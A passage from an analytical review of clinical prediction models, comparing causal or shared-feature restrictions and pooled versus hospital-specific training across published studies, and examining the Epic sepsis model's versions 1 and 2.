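| Next answer correct (ASSISTments) | Other schools | 34.5 |
| Voted in a presidential election | Other regions | 2.6 |
| Receives food stamps | Other regions | 2.4 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Other regions | 1.3 |

In the last three tasks, there was little loss for a shorter feature list to prevent. The benchmarks also include only features available in both the training and test domains, so they leave out local features. They can be used to test whether cutting a shared list further helps, and mostly it doesn't, but they can't be used to measure how much a site loses by using a shared list in the first place.

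*CAFE* (2026) is more favourable to causal methods. It describes a system that uses approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. When the researchers perturbed the features but left the causal mechanisms intact, the system's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest rivals, which rely on correlations. That test suits a causal method by design. In a harder test on census data, the researchers moved models from California to Texas and Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. The system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance, while one rival did worse than the raw features in two of the three moves. This suggests that causal knowledge can help to construct features, which is different from using it to discard every feature that isn't a cause.

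### Why a feature that causes nothing can help

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden causes that vary between sites. In their main synthetic example, a hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome, and its average differs from site to site. A regression on the feature alone and three methods designed for generalisation, including GroupDRO, all get the direction of the relationship wrong, as in Simpson's paradox. Adding summary statistics of the feature for each site, such as its mean, corrects the direction. Adding a proxy, a feature that reflects the hidden variable but has no effect on the outcome, improves the predictions further.

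A proxy for the steroid dose can also help in the blood sugar example. Suppose nurses check patients on steroids more often, so that the number of checks, W, equals the steroid dose plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Checking blood sugar does not affect tomorrow's level, so W is not a cause of it. But with W in the model, the best coefficients on today's reading are 1.17 at A, 0.96 at B and 0.67 at C, much closer together than the 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 without it. The pooled model trained at A and B now has an error of 1.22 at C, down from 2.36.

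This depends on nurses at C having the same habit. If they checked everyone on a schedule unrelated to steroids, W would be pure noise there. If its variance stayed the same, it would raise the pooled model's error at C to 2.85, which is worse than having no proxy. The number of checks is the kind of workflow feature that modellers following the invariance argument would remove. Whether removing it helps or hurts C depends on how C's nurses schedule checks, which the data from A and B don't show.

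The theory in Reddy and colleagues' paper is less solid than the example. Their central result is that, when a hidden cause shifts, a model should learn the relationships specific to each site as well as it can. The proof relies on two inequalities about how much the features and the outcome reveal about the site. By definition, both can hold only when each is an exact equality, so the result covers a special case at best. Their claim that proxies reduce concept shift tends to hold, but the nurses at C are an exception.

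Their estimates of concept shift in real data also have a problem. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so the site can't provide more than one bit about it, but the estimates for seven of their eight datasets are between 1.88 and 2.13.

The accuracy figures don't depend on those estimates. Reddy and colleagues compared five training methods on the eight datasets, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table shows average accuracy in the new domain for the three highest-scoring methods.

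| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| GroupDRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features add 0.28 points for boosted trees and slightly lower the score for the other two methods. So these data strongly support using the arguably causal features as well as the undisputed causes, but only weakly support adding the rest.

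### New sites and sites with their own data

The case for stable features applies to a model that will run at a hospital but was trained without any outcomes from it. The designer of such a model has good reason to leave out the calcium order. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has no such reason, because the order marks its sicker patients and the model will never run elsewhere. Stability over time still matters there, since the feature could stop working as soon as the hospital changes its routine tests. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting hospital deaths across a change of clinical information system as one task where causal methods may prove useful.

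Many hospitals have a few outcomes of their own and models from elsewhere. Kostin and colleagues study a site choosing among several models, each trained elsewhere on a different set of features. If two models differ in error by Δ, the site needs on the order of 1/Δ records to pick the better one reliably, plus a minimum number that grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ records, no method can reliably pick the better one.

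In the skin cancer example, the difference between using all four features and using the causes with the stable symptom is 0.83 when t = 3 and 0.06 when t = 1. The site therefore needs about fifteen times as many records to choose correctly after the smaller shift, but a wrong choice then makes a difference of only 0.06. A site can also compare the candidates with a model trained only on its own records. Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure that uses that model when no candidate does about as well.

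### Shared features need not be stable

Restricting a model to shared features does not necessarily make it more robust. The restriction selects features by availability, and a feature can be available at every site without having the same meaning at each. Every hospital in the X-ray study could supply X-rays, but the images still revealed which hospital took them. Any hospital that records addresses can calculate how far patients travelled, but distance predicted admission in Boston and not at South Shore. All four psychiatric sites in the readmission study recorded length of stay, but its coefficient changed sign between them.

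A feature can be stable even if some sites can't supply it. The antibiotic project dropped temperature and blood pressure because one hospital couldn't supply them, though a fever is presumably as informative about infection in Texas as in California. It kept the neighbourhood deprivation score, which differs so much between Stanford and East Carolina that it nearly identifies the hospital. Keeping only the features available at every hospital therefore removed some that a search for stable relationships would probably have kept.

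Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, thinks whether a model should be stable across sites depends largely on what it predicts. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he argues that a model which predicts a physiological outcome from physiological data should work everywhere, and that he wouldn't trust one that didn't. His example is the American equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Readmission depends on how hospitals discharge patients and how people use healthcare, so Shah would suspect that something was wrong with a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He groups sepsis and mortality with readmission as operational outcomes.

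The distinction is useful, but physiological inputs aren't enough to make a model stable. The blood sugar model uses only physiological inputs, yet it fails at C because doctors there respond to high readings differently. Even predictions of heart disease risk can be partly wrong. The two British scores ranked people about equally well, but one would have sent nearly twice as many men for treatment as the other. Physiological inputs may improve a model's ranking of patients more than its calibration, though one pair of scores is weak evidence for that.

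For operational outcomes, Shah wants hospitals to share recipes for training and testing models, but to fit the models themselves. He thinks the demand for generalisable models comes partly from vendors, who earn more if they can build a model once and sell it ten times, and from journal reviewers, who push researchers toward models that are mediocre everywhere. His proposal works best for a hospital with many cases of the outcome being predicted. The smallest health system in the intensive-care study had about 44 cases of severely low sodium, so its model could overfit even with the best recipe available.

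## Pooled against site-specific models in hospital studies

Shah's advice that hospitals should fit their own models makes sense if a hospital's own records and local features improve its predictions more than other hospitals' records do. Several teams have tested this by comparing the two kinds of model at hospitals, and the results vary widely. In one study, a multi-hospital model tested at a new hospital did no better than guessing. In another, none of the 23 hospitals did best with its own model.

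### Three hospitals with partly different records

Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2014), in *A study in transfer learning*, predicted which inpatients would test positive for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals. They used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals in one American network, of which 1,348 led to a positive test. Hospital A has about 180 beds, B about 250 and C more than 900. They turned every variable into yes-or-no features, which gave 578, but only 256 were available at all three hospitals. C had 177 that neither of the others had. Of these, 95 covered medicines patients took at home, and most of the rest covered wards and doctors.

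The team trained logistic regressions on the first year of data and tested them on the second. The table gives each hospital's AUROC and the number of positive cases in its own training data.

| Training records | Features | A (82 cases) | B (161 cases) | C (426 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own | All its own | 0.775 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| The other two hospitals' | Those it has in common with them | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
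| All three hospitals' | The 256 shared | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.766 |
| All three hospitals' | All its own | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.811 |

For the last row, the team kept every feature that the hospital in question recorded and entered zeros for those the other hospitals didn't. This model was the best or nearly the best at every hospital.

The ordinary pooled model, with 256 features, scored 0.043 higher than A's own model and 0.048 lower than C's. A had 344 features but only 82 cases to learn from, so it gained more from the 587 cases at other sites than it lost by giving up features. C had enough cases to use its extra features. The confidence intervals overlap at A and B, so the loss at C is the best established of these differences.

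Wiens and colleagues also measured how much of C's loss came from dropping features. When they refitted C's own model on the same patients without the 177 features that only C had, the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.776, about four-fifths of the gap between C's own model and the pooled one. The remaining 0.010 combines the heterogeneity loss with the loss of a few features that C shared with only one other hospital. The shorter feature list was therefore the main problem at C, and refitting the coefficients locally would have recovered little.

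At hospitals B and C, a model trained on 5,000 of the hospital's own admissions beat one trained on 10,000 admissions from the other two hospitals, although the outside model also lacked the local features. At A, the model trained on outside admissions did better.

It was hard to guess which hospital's records would improve predictions at another. When Wiens and colleagues trained on equal amounts of data from hospitals B and C, C's data seemed to work better for predictions at hospital A, even though B is ten miles from A and shares more features with it.

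### Three emergency departments

*Prediction across healthcare settings* covers 288,962 emergency visits to Boston Children's Hospital, Children's Hospital Los Angeles and South Shore Hospital. The researchers used boosted trees to predict whether the patient was admitted, limiting each model to 20 features chosen from thousands. The table gives the AUROC at each hospital, with a range where they tried models from both of the other hospitals.

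| Model | Boston Children's | Children's Los Angeles | South Shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-specific | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Features chosen elsewhere, model refitted locally | 0.87–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ready-made | 0.62–0.64 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.65–0.74 |

According to the paper's methods section, the researchers combined all three hospitals' visits, trained the pooled model on a random 70% and tested it on the rest. A note under the results instead describes the pooled model as a ready-made one, built on Boston's data and applied unchanged at the other hospitals. The note seems to be a mistake, because the results list Boston's unchanged model separately, with scores of 0.85 in Los Angeles and 0.74 at South Shore, while the pooled model scored 0.93 at both.

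The third row shows why the ready-made models failed. In Boston, the Los Angeles model scored 0.62 when used unchanged. Refitting it locally with the same 20 features raised the score to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a model whose features the researchers had also chosen locally. So most of the loss came from what the model had learned about the features rather than from which features it used. Transfer between the two children's hospitals worked better in the other direction, with Boston's model performing fairly well in Los Angeles.

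The amount of training data helps explain the tie between pooled and site-specific models. Each hospital had at least 53,000 visits for training, which is plenty for 20 features, so more data could add little. The pooled trees could also partly distinguish the hospitals by age, since the median patient was 46 at South Shore and about 5 or 6 at the other two. The limit of 20 features also left the site-specific models little room to benefit from local features.

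### A collapse at a new hospital

The Dynamic Criticality Index is a set of four neural networks that estimate whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward between 6 and 30 hours later. Its inputs are age, 30 laboratory tests, 6 vital signs and 143 categories of medication. On 7,054 admissions from a multi-hospital database, which the developers treated as a simulated children's hospital, the AUROCs were about 0.95.

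Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, tested the networks at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROCs were 0.493 to 0.545. With a cut-off of 50%, the networks identified fewer than 1% of the six-hour periods that children spent in intensive care. The team then trained new networks on the hospital's own records, using the same variables and methods, and these had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.944.

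Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to local policy. Children's National sends every child under three who needs continuous asthma medication to intensive care, along with every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Other hospitals may treat these children on a ward. The number of beds and nurses also affects who is admitted to intensive care.

These policies could lower a model's performance, but they probably can't explain all of this drop. Very sick children go to intensive care everywhere, and 70% to 80% of the 30 features that most often influenced the outside networks were also in the local networks' top 30. A mismatch between the hospital's data and the networks' expected inputs, such as different units, could also make the predictions no better than chance. Patel and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

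Much of the local networks' high AUROC reflects children who stayed where they were, because only about 2% of the six-hour periods involved a child who was changing location. Some drugs indicate a child's current location. For example, ventilated children at this hospital receive several lubricants. For children who moved from a ward to intensive care, the local networks' predictions were right 73% to 81% of the time, at a cut-off that identified 95% of all intensive-care periods. These predictions are still useful, but predicting moves is harder than the overall scores suggest.

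### Where other hospitals' records win

*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* reports the opposite result for death in hospital, an outcome that depends less on local policy. The researchers used 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals in eICU, training a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and applying it to the other half. Its 82 features came mainly from vital signs and laboratory tests. At the largest test hospital, they compared it with models trained on increasing numbers of that hospital's own patients.

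The outside model had an AUROC of 0.849. The local model had 0.614 with the first 200 patients and 0.796 with all 2,400, still well behind. The study scored both models on the same 500 patients and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. Two other hospitals showed similar patterns.

The outside model's quality varied widely between hospitals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. Some of this variation is chance, since the smallest hospitals had only about 500 patients. The researchers also left out treatments, such as ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. This removed many of the features most likely to reflect local habits, but it also left the local models with no local features to use. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of training on more patients but gives little evidence of how much a shorter feature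 list hurts predictions.

Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same question in *Exploring the limits of localization*. They predicted kidney injury after heart surgery using data on 66,166 operations in a network of 31 American hospitals, with 426 predictors that every hospital supplied. They trained boosted trees on operations at 23 hospitals up to February 2020 and tested them on operations from the next two years. They also held back four hospitals entirely.

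The pooled model predicted any kidney injury with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 overall for the local models. The gap was about as large for more severe injury. At the four hospitals outside the training data, the pooled model scored 0.882. No local model was the best choice at any of the 23 hospitals where the team compared strategies, though the difference was small at the largest ones. A simple average of the hospitals' separate models, which required no sharing of patient records, reached 0.829.

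When the team varied the size of the network, expanding from one hospital to four gave about half of the gain from expanding to 23. So a hospital might not need a national network to get a much better model.

Kidney injury is well suited to pooling because it is defined by blood creatinine, and the same rise in creatinine means much the same thing in any hospital. The most important predictor was also a creatinine measurement, the patient's first after surgery. The local models were also short of data. The hospitals averaged about 1,900 training operations each, and by the formula for linear regression, estimating 426 coefficients from 1,900 records adds about 29% to the expected squared error. Boosted trees don't follow that formula exactly, but it suggests that a local team would have done better with fewer predictors. Cao and colleagues caution that their result may not hold where single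 hospitals have far more cases.

### Hospitals inside and outside the pool

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) compared hospitals that supplied training data with one that didn't. They used data from 44,837 intensive-care patients at three Dutch hospitals, Maasstad, OLVG and Amsterdam University Medical Center. The outcome was death or readmission within seven days of leaving intensive care. The team kept 52 features that were available and relevant at all three hospitals, and trained the pooled model on data from Maasstad and OLVG.

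At those two hospitals, the pooled and local models had the same AUROC, 0.709 at Maasstad and 0.740 at OLVG. At Amsterdam, the pooled model scored 0.711 and the local one 0.765. The team had estimated that a model with 52 features needs 7,300 to 8,800 patients. Each hospital had roughly that many or more for training, which may explain why pooling did not improve performance where local data were available.

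The pooled model's loss at Amsterdam came mostly from overestimating the risk of heart surgery patients. Its AUROC was 0.054 below the local model's overall, but only 0.014 below among heart surgery patients and 0.015 below among all other patients, because its main weakness was ranking the two groups against each other. Among heart surgery patients, 2.2% died or were readmitted, compared with 9.2% of the others, but the pooled model's average predictions were 6.8% and 9.3%. Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery, so the model had learned about these patients only from OLVG, where their rate was 4.3%. Correcting the predictions for this group would probably recover most of the loss.

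*Deep Learning Model for Osteoporosis Screening From Chest Radiographs* (2025) shows a similar pattern for a kind of input that every hospital has. The researchers used X-rays from two hospitals, Ageo and Misato. At Misato, the AUROC was 0.734 for a network trained only at Ageo, 0.804 for one trained on both hospitals and 0.806 for one trained only at Misato. The Ageo network detected 28% of Misato's osteoporosis cases, and adding 250 Misato images to its training data raised this to 65%. With 500 to 4,000 Misato images added, the AUROC there varied between 0.771 and 0.827 without a steady trend, so differences of one or two hundredths may well be noise.

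Pooling also added little at the three American health systems in the study by Burkhart and colleagues, but moving a model from one system to another hurt performance more than pooling helped. The main type of model, a 77-million-parameter network trained to predict the next event in a patient's record, had an average AUROC of 0.810 at the system where it was trained and 0.785 at the others. The AUROC of boosted trees fell about three times as much, from 0.793 to 0.715.

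This suggests that large networks may transfer better, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. For each outcome, the team fitted a logistic regression to the network's internal summary of the patient. The methods section can be read to mean that they fitted this last step on the test site's training data, which would have given the network local outcomes that the trees lacked.

The broadest international comparison is by Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*. They combined about 298,000 stays from seven datasets in the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria to predict death, length of stay, kidney injury and laboratory results. They wrote out each recorded event as text instead of agreeing on shared features, used a language model to translate the Dutch and German words into English, and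 trained one network on the resulting text.

The pooled text model consistently outperformed models trained on a single dataset. Both used each site's full records, so this comparison isolates the effect of pooling. The pooled text model also outperformed models restricted to features that the researchers had aligned by hand. This result is harder to interpret because the models differ in architecture as well as in the information available to them, but it does show that a team can pool records from several countries without first reducing them to a common list of features.

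### Thirty trauma centres

Eckert (2023), in *Adapting Trauma Outcome Prediction Models to Individual Facilities using Transfer Learning*, varied the features and the source of the data separately, which few others have done. Eckert predicted deaths among intensive-care patients at 30 American trauma centres, some of which had only a few deaths a year, and trained three logistic regressions for each centre. The first used the centre's own patients and all available features. The second used the same patients but only the features that also appear in eICU. The third used those shared features and added 6,720 trauma patients from eICU.

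When the models used only the shared features, adding the eICU patients improved the F1 score at 24 of the 30 centres. But the local model with all its features was the best at 13 centres, and the model with the added patients was the best at 12. Their average F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.33. Adding the patients therefore helped about as much as keeping the features that Eckert had to drop to include them. The most important dropped feature was probably the Injury Severity Score, a standard summary of a patient's worst injuries, which eICU doesn't contain.

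The results depended on how many patients had been transferred from another hospital. Borrowing was best at all six centres where fewer than 10% were transfers, and never best at the 11 where more than 30% were. Eckert's explanation is that transferred patients reach the trauma centre hours after their injury, so their first blood pressure reading there reflects a later stage of their condition than it does for patients who came directly.

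### What separates the wins from the losses

The table compares pooled or multi-hospital models with local ones at the same hospitals. The pool is the set of sites whose data trained the multi-site model. When a study had several outcomes or models, the table uses the main one.

| Comparison | Local training data | Hospital in the pool? | Pooled minus local AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, kidney injury | About 1,900 operations per hospital | Yes | +0.085 |
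| *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, death | 2,400 patients | No | +0.053 |
| Wiens and colleagues, hospital A, infection | 11,380 admissions, 82 cases | Yes | +0.043 |
| Burkhart and colleagues, 12 outcomes | 15,000 to 46,000 stays | Yes | +0.006 |
| *Prediction across healthcare settings*, admission | 53,000 to 87,000 visits | Yes | 0.00 |
| Dam and colleagues, Maasstad and OLVG, readmission or death | 8,000 and 15,500 patients | Yes | 0.00 |
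| Wiens and colleagues, hospital B, infection | 14,675 admissions, 161 cases | Yes | −0.016 |
| Wiens and colleagues, hospital C, infection | 39,467 admissions, 426 cases | Yes | −0.048 |
| Dam and colleagues, Amsterdam, readmission or death | 12,300 patients | No | −0.054 |
| Patel and colleagues, intensive care | About 20,000 admissions | No | About −0.40 |

Scarce local data explains the three clear wins for pooling at the top of the table, which are all at hospitals with few cases or few patients relative to the number of features. Once a hospital has tens of thousands of records, the gain from pooling is close to zero, even if its own data are in the pool.

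The two largest losses are at hospitals outside the pool, but the intensive-care mortality model also ran at hospitals outside its pool and still beat the local model. The type of outcome may account for the difference. Staff record death and a rise in creatinine in much the same way everywhere, whereas admission to intensive care is partly the hospital's decision.

But the type of outcome seems to matter mainly for hospitals outside the pool. Admission from an emergency department is also a decision, and models applied unchanged in another emergency department did badly, while the pooled model, trained on data from all three departments, tied with the local ones. The psychiatric readmission study doesn't help settle this because it didn't include a pooled model. With so few studies, it's also hard to separate the effect of the outcome from that of the amount of local data, since the local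 model compared with the pooled mortality model had only 2,400 patients.

The feature lists explain the loss at hospital C, which was in the pool and had plenty of shared records. They can't explain much of the rest of the table, because in most of the other studies the pooled and local models had the same variables to choose from. Several of these comparisons are therefore good evidence about pooling but almost no evidence about the effect of restricting models to shared features.

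### Faults in the comparisons

Some of the gaps are unreliable because the models being compared were tested on different patients. Patel and colleagues scored the outside networks on 26,401 admissions and the local ones on a test set of 3,018. The antibiotic project had the same problem at Mass General Brigham. Different test patients can't explain a gap of 0.4, but they could easily create or hide one of 0.02.

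The headline figures from Cao and colleagues have a milder version of this fault. The local score of 0.770 leaves out hospitals with too few cases to train a local model, while the pooled score includes them. The local score also ranks patients from different hospitals together, using predictions from separate models. If one hospital's model overestimates everyone's risk, the combined AUROC falls even if that model ranks its own patients well. The hospital-by-hospital comparison avoids this second problem, but five of the 23 hospitals couldn't train a local model for any kidney injury, and these counted as losses for the local models.

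A study can also favour pooling by designing the local model poorly. Cao and colleagues used the same 426 predictors for a small hospital as for the whole network. Dam and colleagues kept the existing product's settings for every dataset. These choices make the models easy to compare, but a hospital building its own model would choose features and settings to suit its data.

The choice of metric can also change which approach performs better. When Eckert tuned the trauma models for the F1 score, borrowing beat the local model with the same features at 24 of 30 centres. When Eckert tuned them for the AUROC, borrowing did so at only 9. Any claim that one approach wins at most hospitals needs support from a second metric, especially when each hospital has few deaths.

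The emergency-department researchers split their 288,962 visits at random into training and test data. The visits came from 191,449 patients, so some patients were probably in both sets. The pooled and site-specific models had the same advantage, but a random split can't show how either would perform a year later. Wiens et al. and Cao et al. tested on later periods, which is closer to how a hospital would use a model.

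The most common problem is that researchers change the features and the training data together, or change only the training data. Few run anything like the four-way comparison from the blood sugar example, which separates the loss due to restricting features from the loss due to heterogeneity. Wiens and colleagues came close at hospital C, and Eckert did something similar with borrowed patients.

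Studies usually leave out a local model with only the shared features, although a team that has already fitted a local model only has to delete some columns and fit it again. Dam and colleagues were in a good position to do this because they had cut an existing feature list down to the 52 that suited all three hospitals, dropping features such as the number of measurements. However, they compared the hospitals' models only on the shorter list.

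## A deployed case: the Epic sepsis model before and after local training

Epic Systems, an American health-record software company, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The first version used the same coefficients at every hospital, while each health system can train the second on its own past patients. This is the best-documented switch from one fixed model to locally trained ones, but it has the same fault as many research comparisons because several things changed at once.

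### One set of coefficients for every hospital

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which shrinks the coefficients during fitting to limit overfitting. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built it on 405,000 encounters from three health care organisations. Every other customer received the model ready-made. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the software alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

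In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of the stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight to find one case.

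Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

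The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists as a possible reason for the model's poor results. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis bill much as a calcium test predicted admission in the emergency-department study, because it shows that a doctor is already worried. Every hospital records antibiotic orders, so restricting the model to shared features would not remove them.

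Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital to measure how much the scores depended on what doctors had already done. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model less data, so doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop.

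Epic replied to the 2021 study that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check more patients, and that each health system needs to set its own. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but it would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. A 2023 study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital from the study's researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

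| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC of version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The link with the sepsis rate comes mostly from hospitals A and B, and the other seven show little pattern. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, performance would still vary somewhat between hospitals under any model, because the AUROC can be low even at a hospital where the model's coefficients are exactly right.

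Results were also poor at two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, counted 5,433 patients with sepsis. The software alerted staff to 2,253 of them, and half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers think the departments' mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those Epic used to develop the model. This may have contributed to the poor results, but they didn't test it.

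### What each health system trains

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees. Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to Sepsis-3, a published definition that requires both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. An infection counts as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham set up the model. Epic fixed the architecture, the inputs and the hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't change, such as tree depth). Mass General Brigham matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from early 2023. The trees therefore reflect how the inputs relate to sepsis among its own patients.

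The model has 66 features, drawn from 900 candidate variables. Epic recommends training it on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. At Mass General Brigham's sepsis rate of 2.9%, that many encounters would include about 1,000 sepsis cases, or 15 per feature, which is above the rule-of-thumb minimum of ten.

This is close to Shah's proposal that hospitals share a recipe and fit the model themselves, except that hospitals can't add their own inputs. Local training can therefore remove the heterogeneity loss but not the feature loss.

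Local training here also means training for a whole health system. Mass General Brigham's model serves two academic centres, five community hospitals and two small critical access hospitals, so it is itself pooled. In the psychiatric readmission study, the coefficient for length of stay had opposite signs at different hospitals in this network. The sepsis model shows no obvious problem of this kind, with AUROCs of 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the critical access hospitals. But Dutta and colleagues didn't train a separate model for any hospital, so they couldn't measure how much that might improve predictions.

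### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system began using it. All four had first trained it on their own records. Version 1 kept running without alerting anyone, so the team could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and version 2 did better at every system.

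For each system, the team found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
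| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Local training therefore didn't put the scores on a common scale. The scores also aren't probabilities, although recalibration could convert them.

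The differences in AUROC follow a similar pattern to those of version 1. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large academic centres that treat more complicated patients, and more of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get blood test results. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no complete blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. Every hospital measures blood counts, so they are a shared feature in the usual sense, but at Michigan the result came too late for 30% of sepsis cases. These patients had no usable prediction before their sepsis began,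 and the AUROCs don't count them as misses.

The comparison may also slightly favour version 2. Its alerts were live, and a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert could prompt those actions and so help make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

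False alarms remain common even with the better model. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues ran Mass General Brigham's model silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024, so its scores couldn't influence doctors. They checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged patients who have the outcome across all thresholds. This area tends to be lower for rarer outcomes.

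| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting the quality of hospital care | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the sepsis definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Comparing sepsis studies is therefore risky unless they use the same definition. The 2021 Michigan study's definition differed from both Epic's and Wong and colleagues', so the rise there from 0.63 to 0.82 overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount.

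The choice of patients also affects the AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was only reacting to doctors' actions, as version 1 had seemed to do. Excluding scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order didn't lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75, although the paper's discussion says there was no significant loss. The area under the precision-recall curve rose to 0.38 in the same analysis, so the mix of patients may have changed as well.

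### How much local training adds

Version 2 is trained locally, but it also differs from version 1 in its algorithm, features and outcome label. Any of these changes could have raised the AUROC. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had trained version 2 locally, so the team couldn't tell how it would have performed without local training.

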